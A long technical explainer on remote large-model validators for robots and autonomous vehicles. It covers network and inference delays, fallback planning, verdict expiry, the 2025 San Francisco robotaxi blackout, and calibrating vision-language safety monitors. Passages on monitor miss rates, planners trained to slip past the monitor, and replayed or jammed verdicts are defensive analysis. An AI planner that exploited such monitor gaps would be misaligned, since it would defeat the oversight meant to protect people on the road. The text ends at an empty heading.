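The network adds a round-trip delay. *AsyncShield* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 200 milliseconds between a four-legged robot on Wi-Fi and a model on a cloud server. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, has to travel that distance four times per exchange, which takes at least 0.48 seconds at the speed of light. For a satellite at 550 kilometres, the same calculation gives under 10 milliseconds, so distance is no longer the main problem.

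The average delay on a wireless link understates how long some messages take. Yang and colleagues simulated a poor link by drawing 90% of one-way delays from between 0.15 and 0.25 seconds and the other 10% from between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The average is 0.28 seconds, but the 95th percentile is 1 second and the 99th is 1.4 seconds. These delays are the team's assumptions rather than measurements of a mobile network, but on a link like this, messages would regularly miss a deadline based on the average.

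Running the model usually takes longer than sending data over the network. Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi (2026), in *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception*, sent images from a humanoid robot to the same 11-billion-parameter model in the cloud and on a server at the edge of the mobile network. The cloud took 1,685 milliseconds from image capture to final text, and the edge server took 1,600. Moving the model to the edge cut the delay by only 5%, though the comparison is rough because the hardware differed. On the edge server, generating the answer took over 85% of the total time.

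A validator can deliver its verdict sooner by sending a single word, such as "Reject", and explaining it later for the log. In the *OpenGlass* tests, the cloud model Qwen-VL-Max produced its first word after 616 milliseconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 5,428 milliseconds, probably because it reasoned before answering. With the time for capture and packing added, Qwen-VL-Max would return a verdict in about one second.

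The final onboard check is quick by comparison. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), a drone's computer took an average of 23 milliseconds to recalculate its flight path and all its fallback paths.

### Response times with and without long reasoning

The most capable models are much slower. In September 2026, *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four of them drive a real Toyota Corolla at low speed around a course of cones, with a safety driver's foot over the brake. The car connected to the remote models through a phone hotspot. GPT-6 Astra, the fastest, took a median of 4.9 seconds to issue a command, and Claude Fable 5.1 took 22.2 seconds. The models were driving rather than validating, but a validator would face similar delays.

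*LocalNav* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a mean response time of 10.86 seconds over 475 queries from a robot-navigation system, with a median of 9.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 5.74. A lognormal distribution, a common shape for waiting times, fits these figures closely and would put the 95th percentile at about 22 seconds and the 99th at about 31.

Long reasoning accounts for much of the delay but doesn't always improve the answer much. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on 40 harbour scenes containing a fire, a person overboard, a warning sign or the flag that marks divers below. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it identified the hazard, explained why it mattered and proposed a sensible response. GPT-4.1 scored 0.830 in 5.7 seconds. GPT-5 scored 0.833 in 7.1 seconds with minimal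 reasoning and 0.866 in 59.2 seconds with high reasoning. The uncertainty on each score is about 0.06, so the extra 52 seconds did not clearly improve GPT-5's score.

| Model | Typical response | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max (first word only) | 0.6 s | 9 m | *OpenGlass* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 68 m | *DrivingBench* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 75 m | *DrivingBench* |
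| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 s | 79 m | Christensen and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5 s | 132 m | *LocalNav* |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 174 m | *DrivingBench* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 308 m | *DrivingBench* |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.2 s | 822 m | Christensen and colleagues |

These figures give only a range, because the tasks and reasoning settings differ too much to rank the models. They show that a 2-second verdict requires a model that answers almost immediately, such as the decision models that Zhu and colleagues adopted for their robot arm. The largest models, when they reason at length, are suitable only for machines that can wait for a verdict.

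### Which decisions can wait

*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* distinguishes control tasks by time scale, with stabilisation in milliseconds, safety supervision in seconds and optimisation in minutes. Applied to a remote validator, this gives a rough guide:

| Decision | Time available | Can a remote model check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Balance, steering and motor control | Milliseconds | No |
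| Emergency braking | Milliseconds to about a second | No |
| Manoeuvres such as changing lane, giving way or starting to land | Seconds | Only with a fast model and a hazard visible early, or if the machine can slow down or wait |
| Routes, missions and landing sites | Minutes | Yes, even with long reasoning |

The onboard system handles emergency braking even when a second or so is available. The automatic brake in Ma and colleagues' car acts 1.5 seconds before a predicted collision, and a verdict that took one second would use up most of that time.

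The deadline in the middle row depends on the vehicle as much as on the decision. A multi-rotor drone can extend its deadline from seconds to minutes by hovering before it lands, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. In 30 seconds, a boat moving at one knot covers about 15 metres, and a car at 50 km/h covers over 400.

Even a slow machine can miss a deadline if its designers plan for its average speed. The wheeled robot in *IntentNav* (2026) queries a vision-language model for its next target when it comes within half a metre of the current one. At its average speed of 0.27 m/s, it covers that distance in 1.85 seconds, and a decision takes 1.4 seconds on the robot's own laptop. But its speed has a standard deviation of 0.19 m/s. At one standard deviation above the average, 0.46 m/s, the robot arrives in 1.1 seconds, before the decision is ready. A remote model that took 5 seconds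 would be too late even at the average speed.

### AESOP: keeping the fallbacks open

A different approach is to plan the motion around the delay. Sinha and colleagues introduced this in 2024 with AESOP, a system for drones and other fast robots. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, engineers record scenes from ordinary operation. A small language model converts a text description of each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that places descriptions with similar meanings close together.
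2. During flight, onboard software converts each new scene in the same way and compares it with the recorded ones. If nothing in the record is similar enough, it raises an alarm.
3. The alarm triggers a request to a large language model, which receives the scene description and a list of available fallbacks. The model answers that the drone can carry on, or names the fallback to use.
4. While the drone waits for the answer, its controller keeps every fallback on the list within reach.

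The fourth step is the new one. The controller uses model predictive control, which means that it plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first small part of the plan and then plans again. AESOP's controller calculates a path to the drone's destination and one to each fallback site. It requires the fallback paths to share the same commands for the first *K* time steps, where *K* is the longest delay the designers allow for:

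uᵢ(s) = uⱼ(s) for all fallbacks i and j, and for every step s from t up to t + K

Here *u* is the command to the drone, such as an acceleration. The paths must stay together until the answer is due, so that the drone can fly the shared stretch without knowing which fallback the model will choose. This constraint usually makes the drone slow down.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen fallback within a fixed time if at least one fallback is reachable at the start and the answer arrives within *K*. The proof also assumes that the drone moves as the controller predicts and can stay safely in each fallback area.

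The team tested this in 500 simulated deliveries, allowing 1.5 seconds for the language model to respond. A controller that looked for a fallback path only after the response arrived reached the chosen site safely in 15% of runs. A controller that kept fallback paths available but ignored the delay did so in 23%, because the drone kept flying while it waited and could no longer follow the paths it had planned. AESOP succeeded in all 500, which follows from its design because the simulation met the conditions of the proof. The 23% result is more useful because it shows that keeping fallback paths available helps little if the controller ignores the delay.

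For flights with a physical drone, the team timed 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The mean was 3.1 seconds, and the team set *K* to the 95th percentile, 4.3 seconds. The drone's task was to land on a red box, with a blue box and a hovering zone as fallbacks. It diverted to the blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and to the hovering zone when drones occupied both. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also set off the alarm, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

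No answer in these flights took longer than 4.3 seconds, but over many alarms about one in twenty would, and the guarantee does not cover those. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the drone should do when time runs out. Raising *K* to the 99th percentile would make late answers rarer, but the drone would then have to keep its landing sites within reach for longer, which means flying more slowly or staying closer to them. The problem is much worse with GPT-4, whose answers took almost 19 seconds on average.

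A verdict that meets the deadline can still be wrong. In a text-only test about an air taxi, GPT-4, writing out its reasoning, wrongly dismissed 11% of the dangerous anomalies. The model that raises the first alarm also misses some anomalies. On simulated driving scenes, the 110-million-parameter model that runs comfortably on the drone flagged 69% of anomalies, while a seven-billion-parameter model flagged 95%. Both received error-free lists of the objects in view, which a real object detector would not provide.

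### What came after AESOP

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that makes its slow model queries before an alarm so that the robot needs none immediately afterwards. FORTRESS periodically uses a vision-language model to mark possible refuges in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs, and stores their coordinates. A reasoning model also lists general dangers to avoid, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". When an alarm comes, the robot plans a route to a stored refuge, and an embedding model compares nearby objects with the list of dangers.

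This can be as accurate as asking a reasoning model on the spot. On descriptions collected by a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version averaged 90% accuracy across safe and unsafe cases, compared with 87% for the best reasoning model, o3-mini. But accuracy depends heavily on the embedding model. The three tested scored 90%, 73% and 66% on these data, and the best of them here was the worst on two synthetic datasets. An engineer would need data from the actual site to choose among them.

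Christensen and colleagues applied the idea at sea. After an alarm, their system draws numbered paths over open water on the camera image, and a vision-language model picks one or tells the boat to hold its position. A human operator can take over at any time, but the model may have to cover a long wait until then. In experiments the paper cites, operators needed more than 20 seconds to take control of an inland vessel.

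Choosing a path proved harder than describing the danger. In 68% of the 40 scenes, GPT-5 with low reasoning chose a path that most human raters found acceptable, taking about 16 seconds. Always holding position, which takes no time to decide, was acceptable in 45%. In five trials on the water, the whole system worked, but someone triggered the alarm by hand and each answer took about 30 seconds.

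*AutoAgent0* (October 2026), a driving system, addresses the timeout question that AESOP left open. When the car has no acceptable normal plan, a vision-language model picks a recovery manoeuvre, and a separate check tests it before the car moves. The model gets at most three calls, and the car brakes if none produces an acceptable manoeuvre. Three calls of 5 seconds each would take 15 seconds, so the cap on calls also needs a time limit.

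### Verdicts with an expiry time

A verdict applies to the scene at the time the image was taken, but the scene keeps changing. If a validator accepts a lane change and the answer arrives 3 seconds later, another car may have moved into the gap. Each verdict should therefore include the time of its image, the plan it refers to and an expiry time.

*Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) adds conditions to the expiry time. In its highway simulation, software generates several possible futures for each manoeuvre, including ones where the car ahead brakes hard or another vehicle cuts in. A language model picks a manoeuvre early. Its answer includes a period of validity, conditions that must stay true, conditions that cancel it and a fallback action. For example, a decision may hold only while the gap ahead is at least 12 metres, and lapse if a collision would be less than 2 seconds away.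 Onboard software checks these conditions at every step.

With GPT-5.4 mini, the calls to the model took about 4 seconds. When each decision was valid for 1 second, the car was effectively 3.07 seconds behind. When decisions were valid for 4 seconds, the lag fell to about zero because the next one was ready as the last expired. Average speed fell from 73 km/h with 1-second decisions to 69 km/h with 4-second decisions and 50 km/h with 12-second decisions. The car had no collisions in ten short runs at any setting, but that is too few runs to establish much. The true rate of collision-free runs could be as low as 72%, according to the paper's confidence interval.

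These conditions cover distances, times and lanes, so they have the same gap as the simple monitors in runtime assurance. If a police officer steps forward and signals the car to stop, the distance to the vehicle ahead may not change, and the old decision would then stay valid until it expires. A long expiry time hides the delay, but it also lengthens the time during which nothing checks what the scene means.

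In DrivingBench, every command had a duration between 5 and 60 seconds, and the car stopped if no new command arrived before the last one expired. The models received the age of each image, but Astra's commands still typically took effect after the car had moved about 4 metres from where it took the last picture. Fable's best attempt ended when the safety driver braked in front of a traffic island. Fable had ordered a gentle right turn 20 seconds after its last image, and the turn was too wide.

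### Correcting for movement

Part of the staleness is geometric, and onboard software can correct it. In AsyncShield, a cloud model sends a robot five points to follow, measured from the robot's position when it captured the image. The robot keeps a record of its recent positions and directions. When the points arrive, it looks up where it was at the time of the image and recalculates them from where it is now:

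point relative to robot now = T(now)⁻¹ × T(image) × point relative to robot then

The matrix *T* describes the robot's position and direction. If the cloud model places a point 2 metres ahead and the robot has since moved 1 metre towards it, the corrected point is 1 metre ahead. A small onboard model then steers the robot along the points, using a laser scanner to avoid obstacles.

Over 600 simulated runs with the poor link described earlier, AsyncShield reached its goal 76.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a robot that followed the delayed points directly. Most of that difference was not due to the poor link, since the direct method succeeded only 20% of the time even on a good link because it had no obstacle avoidance of its own. Removing only the correction from AsyncShield is a better test of its effect, and this cut success on the poor link from 76.7% to 36.7%. Removing the safety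 constraint on the onboard model cut it further, to 23.3%.

Yang and colleagues also tried the system on a four-legged robot with three different cloud models. Success rates rose from 25–40% to 80–90%, with 20 trials for each model. Only a quarter of these trials included artificially long delays of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

A validator could use the same correction to match a rejection to the right location. A verdict that the pavement 4 metres ahead is wet cement remains useful after the robot has moved 2 metres, because the cement has not moved. The correction cannot detect whether a person has since walked onto a patch that was clear.

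A drone can sometimes make up for a late answer by flying back. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026), a simulated drone that receives an answer 4 to 7 seconds late returns to where it took the picture before turning. In a follow-up, *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026), the drone also slows down while the model works, and a simple controller running 30 to 50 times a second keeps it stable. Flying back is reasonable in an empty corridor, but a car on a motorway cannot do the same.

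### What a late answer can still do

The system should ignore an acceptance that arrives after its deadline, because it approves an action for a scene that no longer exists. A late rejection is still useful as a warning. It may come too late to keep the robot out of a police cordon, but it can stop the robot going further in, bring in a human or alert the next robot on the same street. A late answer can also let a stopped machine move again, as the cloud's answer did for Ma and colleagues' car at the roadworks.

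Acting on a late rejection can be dangerous. A car halfway through a lane change may be safer finishing it than stopping across two lanes. The onboard system therefore has to judge whether acting on the rejection is still safe, which is another reason to keep the last check onboard.

Holding the last command while waiting is a poor choice. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the error for a machine that keeps applying an acceleration that is wrong by Δa for *t* seconds:

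position error = ½ × Δa × t²

An acceleration error of 1 m/s² puts the machine 2 metres off after 2 seconds and 12.5 metres off after 5. The position error stays much smaller if the machine instead follows a planned path, using fresh sensor readings to stay on it.

A small robot-arm experiment supports the same conclusion. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) keeps image processing and the final choice of movement next to the arm, and runs only the large model remotely. With an extra second of delay, the arm still put a toy bear in a box in 8 of 10 trials, and in 7 of 10 when someone moved the target. A competing method that had done equally well without the added delay failed every time.

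Delay may do the most damage in the scenes where a remote validator is most needed. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) tested a simulated robot with delays of up to 400 milliseconds. The longest delay reduced the success rate only from 97% to 92% when the camera was at the angle used in training. With the camera turned by 60 degrees, the same delay reduced success from 57% to 6% and raised the share of runs with a safety violation, such as knocking an object aside or pressing too hard on the table, from 21.5% to 58.5%. A team that measures delay tolerance on familiar roads could therefore set a deadline far too long for unfamiliar ones.

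## What happens when the link drops or many machines ask at once?

Sometimes a deadline passes with no verdict at all, because the link has failed or the validator is busy. The machine must then either proceed on its planner's word or adopt its fallback. Let *p* be the probability that the plan is unsafe, *H* the harm an unsafe plan would do, and *F* the expected cost of the fallback, including the risk that the fallback itself goes wrong. Proceeding is the better choice when:

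p × H < F

The reason for the request affects *p*. When a routine audit goes unanswered, the plan is no more suspect than usual, because the onboard models have detected nothing wrong. If the planner sent the request because its confidence was low, *p* is higher and the case for falling back is stronger. The downside of falling back depends mostly on where the machine is.

A car travelling at 80 km/h takes 68 seconds to drive through a 1.5-kilometre tunnel with no mobile signal. If its rule is to stop after 5 seconds without a link, it will stop about 110 metres inside on every trip, in a lane where the drivers behind don't expect it. A better rule is for the car to treat the tunnel as a known gap in coverage. It keeps more distance, drives on under its onboard checks, and pulls over beyond the exit if the link does not return.

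Self-driving companies have adopted rules of this sort. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how people assist their vehicles remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's robotaxis keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. In both cases, the vehicle first drives some distance relying on the planner alone, so the fallback is only as safe as the planner.

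A drone hovering over a crowd can wait for a verdict only as long as its battery allows. If it has four minutes of power left, needs two and a half to reach a clear landing site and keeps half a minute in reserve, it can wait one minute. After that it has to leave without a verdict, because landing where it is would bring its propellers down among people.

### Stopping can fail

Cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall over, so its emergency stop has to be a controlled movement into a stable pose. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) investigates when such a stop works. The robot, a Unitree G1, takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and puts it down. On a stop command, a separate controller brings the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a set position.

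The team sampled many moments from runs of this task, recreated each one in a simulator and triggered the stop there. A stop counted as safe if the robot reached the stance without falling, hitting anything or exceeding its joint limits. The stop failed from about 28% of the moments sampled in simulated runs and about 35% of those recorded on the physical robot.

In a typical failure, the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something while moving into the stance. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up the object or putting it down. The stop controller had no information about the surroundings, and one that did would probably fail less often. But if the link drops at a random moment in this task, a robot that stops at once has roughly a three-in-ten chance of a collision or a fall. It may be safer to finish putting the object down before stopping.

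Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the robot's current state whether a stop would succeed. On five new runs of the physical robot, the network flagged 94% of the states from which a stop would fail, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of the states from which a stop would succeed. In simulation, a stricter threshold flagged 99.4% of the dangerous states and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe ones.

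The team argues that detection above 99% satisfies SIL 2, a reliability level in industrial safety standards. That seems premature, since the figure comes from simulation and detection on the physical robot was 94%. In another simulated test, a floor with more grip reduced detection from 89% to 75% because the robot's feet stuck and it tipped over. Still, a monitor like this is useful for timing requests. A robot that needs a verdict should request it and wait for the answer before reaching into the cart.

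### Asking before the signal is lost

Five of the seven companies told Markey what their vehicles do without a connection, but none said how often links fail. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so if even 1% of that distance lacked a usable link, they would drive over 40,000 miles a week where a remote model could not check their plans.

A coverage percentage also doesn't show how long each gap is. At 50 km/h, a car crosses a 10-metre gap in under a second, so a hundred such gaps may never delay a verdict. A single one-kilometre gap has the same total length, but it cuts the link for 72 seconds at a stretch. Street-level maps are a poor guide for drones, because mobile masts aim their antennas mainly at the ground, and a drone above the rooftops picks up interference from many distant masts. Drone operators have to measure coverage at flight height.

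If a robot has a coverage map, it can choose where to send its requests. Liu, Ohsita and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, developed a method for this in June 2026. Their wheeled robot gets its next waypoint from a cloud model while it is still driving to the current one. It first estimates how long the next answer will take:

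time needed = upload + download + expected model time + allowance for variation

The robot then searches the path ahead for a request point that meets three conditions. Signal strength is in dBm, where less negative numbers mean a stronger signal.

- The signal at the point is at least −84 dBm.
- Going through the point adds no more than 4 seconds to the trip.
- Further on, but before the waypoint, there is a place with at least −90 dBm that the robot will reach at least half a second after the answer should be ready.

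The robot picks the qualifying point with the quickest route. After it sends the request, its path planner avoids areas with weak coverage and keeps the robot from reaching the waypoint before the answer arrives.

The team tested this in simulation, with a radio map based on Wi-Fi measurements from a real building. The offices had good coverage, but parts of the corridors did not. A stand-in for the cloud model took about 6 seconds per answer. Each method had 165 runs, split equally among three waypoint spacings. The last column gives the range of average failure rates across the spacings.

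| How the robot asks | Runs completed (of 165) | Requests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at each waypoint, then asks | 60 | 44–49% |
| Every 5 seconds | 146 | 4–8% |
| Every 10 seconds | 149 | 7–19% |
| Early, while keeping to paths with at least −84 dBm | 32 | 6–14% |
| Early, from wherever it happens to be | 129 | 14–19% |
| Early, from a chosen request point | 162 | Under 1% |

The last two rows differ only in the choice of request point, and changing it raised completed runs from 129 to 162. Staying within strong coverage for the whole route worked badly because many waypoints lay outside it, so the robot often found no permitted route.

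These results depend on an accurate map. The simulated radio used the same map as the planner, but in a real building, people, furniture and network traffic change the reception. The robot also had a low top speed of 0.22 metres per second, so it moved at most 1.3 metres during a 6-second wait for an answer. A car at 50 km/h would move 83 metres in that time.

The method is further limited for a validator because a machine can only ask about what it can already detect. A car approaching a tunnel can get a verdict on entering it, but not on how to pass a broken-down lorry 800 metres inside.

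### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm its choice before it crosses. This closely resembles remote validation by a large model, except that the validator is a person.

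The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, with little trouble at first. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that as the outage continued into the evening, the cars met more and more dark signals and sent more requests for confirmation, according to The Voice of San Francisco. He said the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer.

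*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator that includes data from Waymo, reports that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, almost two per car, and in 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times. Waymo counted two cases in which first responders had to move a car, but the city's records show at least four.

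The stalled cars got in the way of emergency crews:

- The first fire crew to reach the substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get through.
- A stalled car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:40 p.m., a car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher who called Waymo at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

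Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The hotline became a second overloaded queue on a day when the city's 911 centre received about 40% more calls than usual. Eventually, the mayor contacted the company directly. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports of stalled cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

Dispatchers had already failed to get an effective response from the same hotline during another emergency in June 2025, despite five calls lasting 38 minutes in total. A 2024 California law requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds, but it gave them until July 2026 to comply.

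### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter dated 17 February 2026 that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or one assistant for about 43 cars. Roughly half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

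At the hearing, a city supervisor questioned the use of assistants in the Philippines. Going by these medians, the distance adds only about 0.2 seconds to a round trip, too little to explain stops of more than two minutes. The average request takes "a matter of seconds" in total, so most of the normal wait is for a person to become free, look at the scene and answer.

These figures are for ordinary conditions. Markey asked for the average and worst-case delay, but Waymo gave the median. None of the seven companies disclosed how often assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that frequency, outsiders can't calculate how close 70 assistants are to their limit on a normal day.

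Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The 7,000 crossings support his view, since the cars' plan for dark signals was mostly sound but the arrangement for confirming it failed.

Waymo's main remedy was an update that gives the cars information about power outages so that they cross dark signals "more decisively". Waymo also says it has improved its emergency staffing. The update shifts the default from waiting towards proceeding and reduces the assistants' workload by removing some checks. This change is reasonable if the planner is reliable at dark signals, but Waymo has not published how many of the 7,000 crossings went ahead without a confirmation.

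### Why the requests arrive together

An event that makes one planner uncertain usually makes nearby planners uncertain at the same time. Suppose each of 3,000 cars independently has a 1% chance of needing an assistant at any moment. On average 30 will need one, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 70 assistants would almost never all be busy. If a blackout then affects 829 cars in one city and 10% of them request help at once, that city alone sends 83 requests, more than the 70 assistants can take. Staffing based on average demand therefore leaves too few assistants when the checks matter most.

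The same event can also damage the network. In an article republished by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson attributed some of the delays to the outage's "impact on local connectivity". In its later account, Waymo mentions only the spike in requests and the backlog, so it is unclear how much the network contributed. An earthquake could do more damage to power and communications. In a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said companies should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

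Stalled machines also obstruct each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so certain cars might have to move first. A validator that judges one plan at a time could accept a plan that a car at the back of the jam cannot carry out until the car in front moves.

A fallback that is safe for one car can be dangerous when a whole fleet uses it. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure", and the cause was still under investigation when Reuters (2026) covered the incident the next day. EVMagz reported that Baidu's customer service staff blamed network problems, but the company had not confirmed this. If the staff were right, each car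 may have stopped as designed when its link failed.

### How a small overload makes every verdict late

An AI validator can also fall behind. Imagine one that can give 10 verdicts a second to a fleet that normally asks for 4. A storm raises demand to 12, and the backlog grows by 2 requests a second. After ten minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one waits:

1,200 ÷ 10 = 120 seconds

The checking fails long before that. If the verdict deadline is 3 seconds, new requests start to miss it once 30 are waiting, which happens after 15 seconds. From then on, a validator that answers requests in order works at full capacity but delivers every verdict too late, even though demand is only 20% above capacity. After ten minutes, when demand falls back to 4 requests a second, the backlog takes another 200 seconds to clear.

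The remedy is to refuse requests that the validator cannot answer in time. The validator would then give timely verdicts to 10 of every 12 cars and immediately signal the other two to use their fallback. Cars must also not keep repeating their requests. If every car in a backlog of 1,200 resent its request every 10 seconds, the cars would add 120 requests a second to a system that can handle 10.

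One verdict could also serve several cars. When twenty cars reach the same dark intersection, the validator could judge it once and send the result to all of them. This would save capacity, but a mistake would mislead all twenty cars.

### Provider outages, silent updates and forged verdicts

If the validator is a hosted model, an outage at the provider cuts off the whole fleet's access to it at once. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. When one of Waymo's human assistance centres fails, Waymo moves the work to another. A fleet could similarly switch to a second model, but only if the operator has already measured that model's miss rate and reserved enough capacity.

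The provider may also update the model without changing its name. To guard against this, an operator can ask for a fixed version, record the version with every verdict, and rerun a set of known scenes each day. With 200 unsafe scenes and a miss rate of 5%, the model should miss about 10. If it misses 20, which is more than three standard deviations above that, it has probably changed. Detecting a smaller change takes more scenes.

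The machine also has to check that a verdict is genuine. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that its vehicles and remote systems authenticate each other with digital certificates, and that the system blocks expired or unauthorised commands. An attacker could record a genuine acceptance and send it again after it should have expired, so a validator should digitally sign the whole verdict, including its expiry time.

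Signatures do not help against an attacker who jams the link, because the machine then receives no verdict and switches to its fallback. If the fallback is to stop in the lane, a jammer can stop every car within range that is waiting for a verdict. The attack is less harmful if the car pulls off the road before stopping.

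## How well do large models recognise an unsafe plan?

A verdict can be wrong even if it is genuine and arrives on time. In a driving test from October 2026, Marques and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave a vision-language model the front camera image with the car's planned path drawn in blue and yellow dots showing where the car would be every half-second. They asked it to judge the path "safe" or "unsafe".

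The 40,455 images came from runs of a driving planner called SimLingo in the CARLA simulator, in scenes with hard braking, pedestrians on the road or a wall. A plan counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds led to a collision. The results are miss rates on unsafe plans that SimLingo itself produced.

Both models tested were poor at recognising unsafe plans when simply prompted for an answer. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 95.4% of the unsafe plans and Cosmos-Reason2-8B accepted 60.9%. Neither had been trained for the task, and both are small for a data centre, with eight billion parameters each.

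### Putting a ceiling on the miss rate

Marques and colleagues then applied conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled cases to decide how suspicious a plan must look before it triggers an alarm. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a ceiling for the miss rate, here 10%.
2. The model gives each of *n* plans already known to be unsafe a probability of being unsafe.
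3. Software ranks these plans from most to least suspicious. The probability at position (n + 1) × (1 − ceiling), rounded up, becomes the threshold.
4. In operation, any plan at or above the threshold triggers an alarm.

With 99 unsafe plans ranked from highest to lowest estimated collision probability, and a 10% ceiling on missed unsafe plans, the threshold is the probability of the 90th plan. If that is 3%, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the model's estimated probability of a collision is at least 3%. A new unsafe plan is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible positions in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the 90th plan and being missed.

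The full method also gives more weight to labelled scenes that resemble the current one, and it replaces the model's stated probability with the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state just before it answers. The table shows the results on 15,321 images from scenarios not used for calibration.

| Version | Qwen: miss rate | Qwen: false-alarm rate | Cosmos: miss rate | Cosmos: false-alarm rate |
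|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 95.4% | 0.3% | 60.9% | 1.9% |
| Full method | 10.4% | 51.8% | 11.6% | 44.5% |
| Same threshold in every scene | 22.5% | 27.7% | 19.5% | 30.4% |
| Final correction shared by safe and unsafe cases | 29.1% | 15.4% | 33.3% | 11.9% |
| No probe | 0.8% | 95.6% | 0.4% | 99.0% |

The full method brought the miss rate close to the 10% target, but it flagged about half of the safe plans. With Qwen, only one alarm in four was real, even though one in six test plans was unsafe. For over a third of the images, the monitor returned both "safe" and "unsafe". In these cases, a car could slow down instead of stopping, which would make the false alarms less disruptive.

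Calibration mainly changes how readily the monitor raises an alarm. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the percentage of unsafe plans caught gives one measure of how well the monitor separates safe plans from unsafe ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. The full method with Qwen scores 38, while the version with a shared correction scores 56. The full method catches more unsafe plans but also raises many more false alarms.

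The result in the last row is a problem especially for remote validators. Without the probe, the monitor flagged nearly everything, and the probe needs access to the model's internal state. Marques and colleagues used open-weight models for this reason. An operator could run an open-weight model on its own servers, but the provider of a closed model normally returns only text or probabilities.

### When the ceiling no longer holds

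The 10% ceiling depends on future unsafe plans coming from the same pool as the labelled ones, a condition called exchangeability. A new city, a snowy winter or an update to the planner can violate it. Training the planner to pass the monitor also violates it, because this favours plans the monitor wrongly accepts.

Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not meet the condition. Successive frames of a drive are nearly identical, and all 40,455 came from 90 drives through 30 scenarios, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent frames would. The test scenarios also differed from those used for calibration. The miss rates still came out near 10%, which is encouraging but was not mathematically guaranteed.

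Even when the condition holds, the ceiling applies only to the average over all unsafe plans. Suppose one unsafe plan in ten involves a police officer's hand signal. A monitor could miss all of these plans, catch every other unsafe plan and still meet a 10% ceiling. An operator who cares about a particular hazard therefore has to collect labelled cases of it and calibrate the monitor on them separately.

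Plans are hard to label for the errors a large validator is meant to catch. A simulator can determine whether a path ends in a collision, but a person has to judge whether a car should have given way. Marques and colleagues suggest that failing to yield and breaking traffic rules could be studied next, but note that reliable labels for them are hard to obtain.

### A monitor for crash videos

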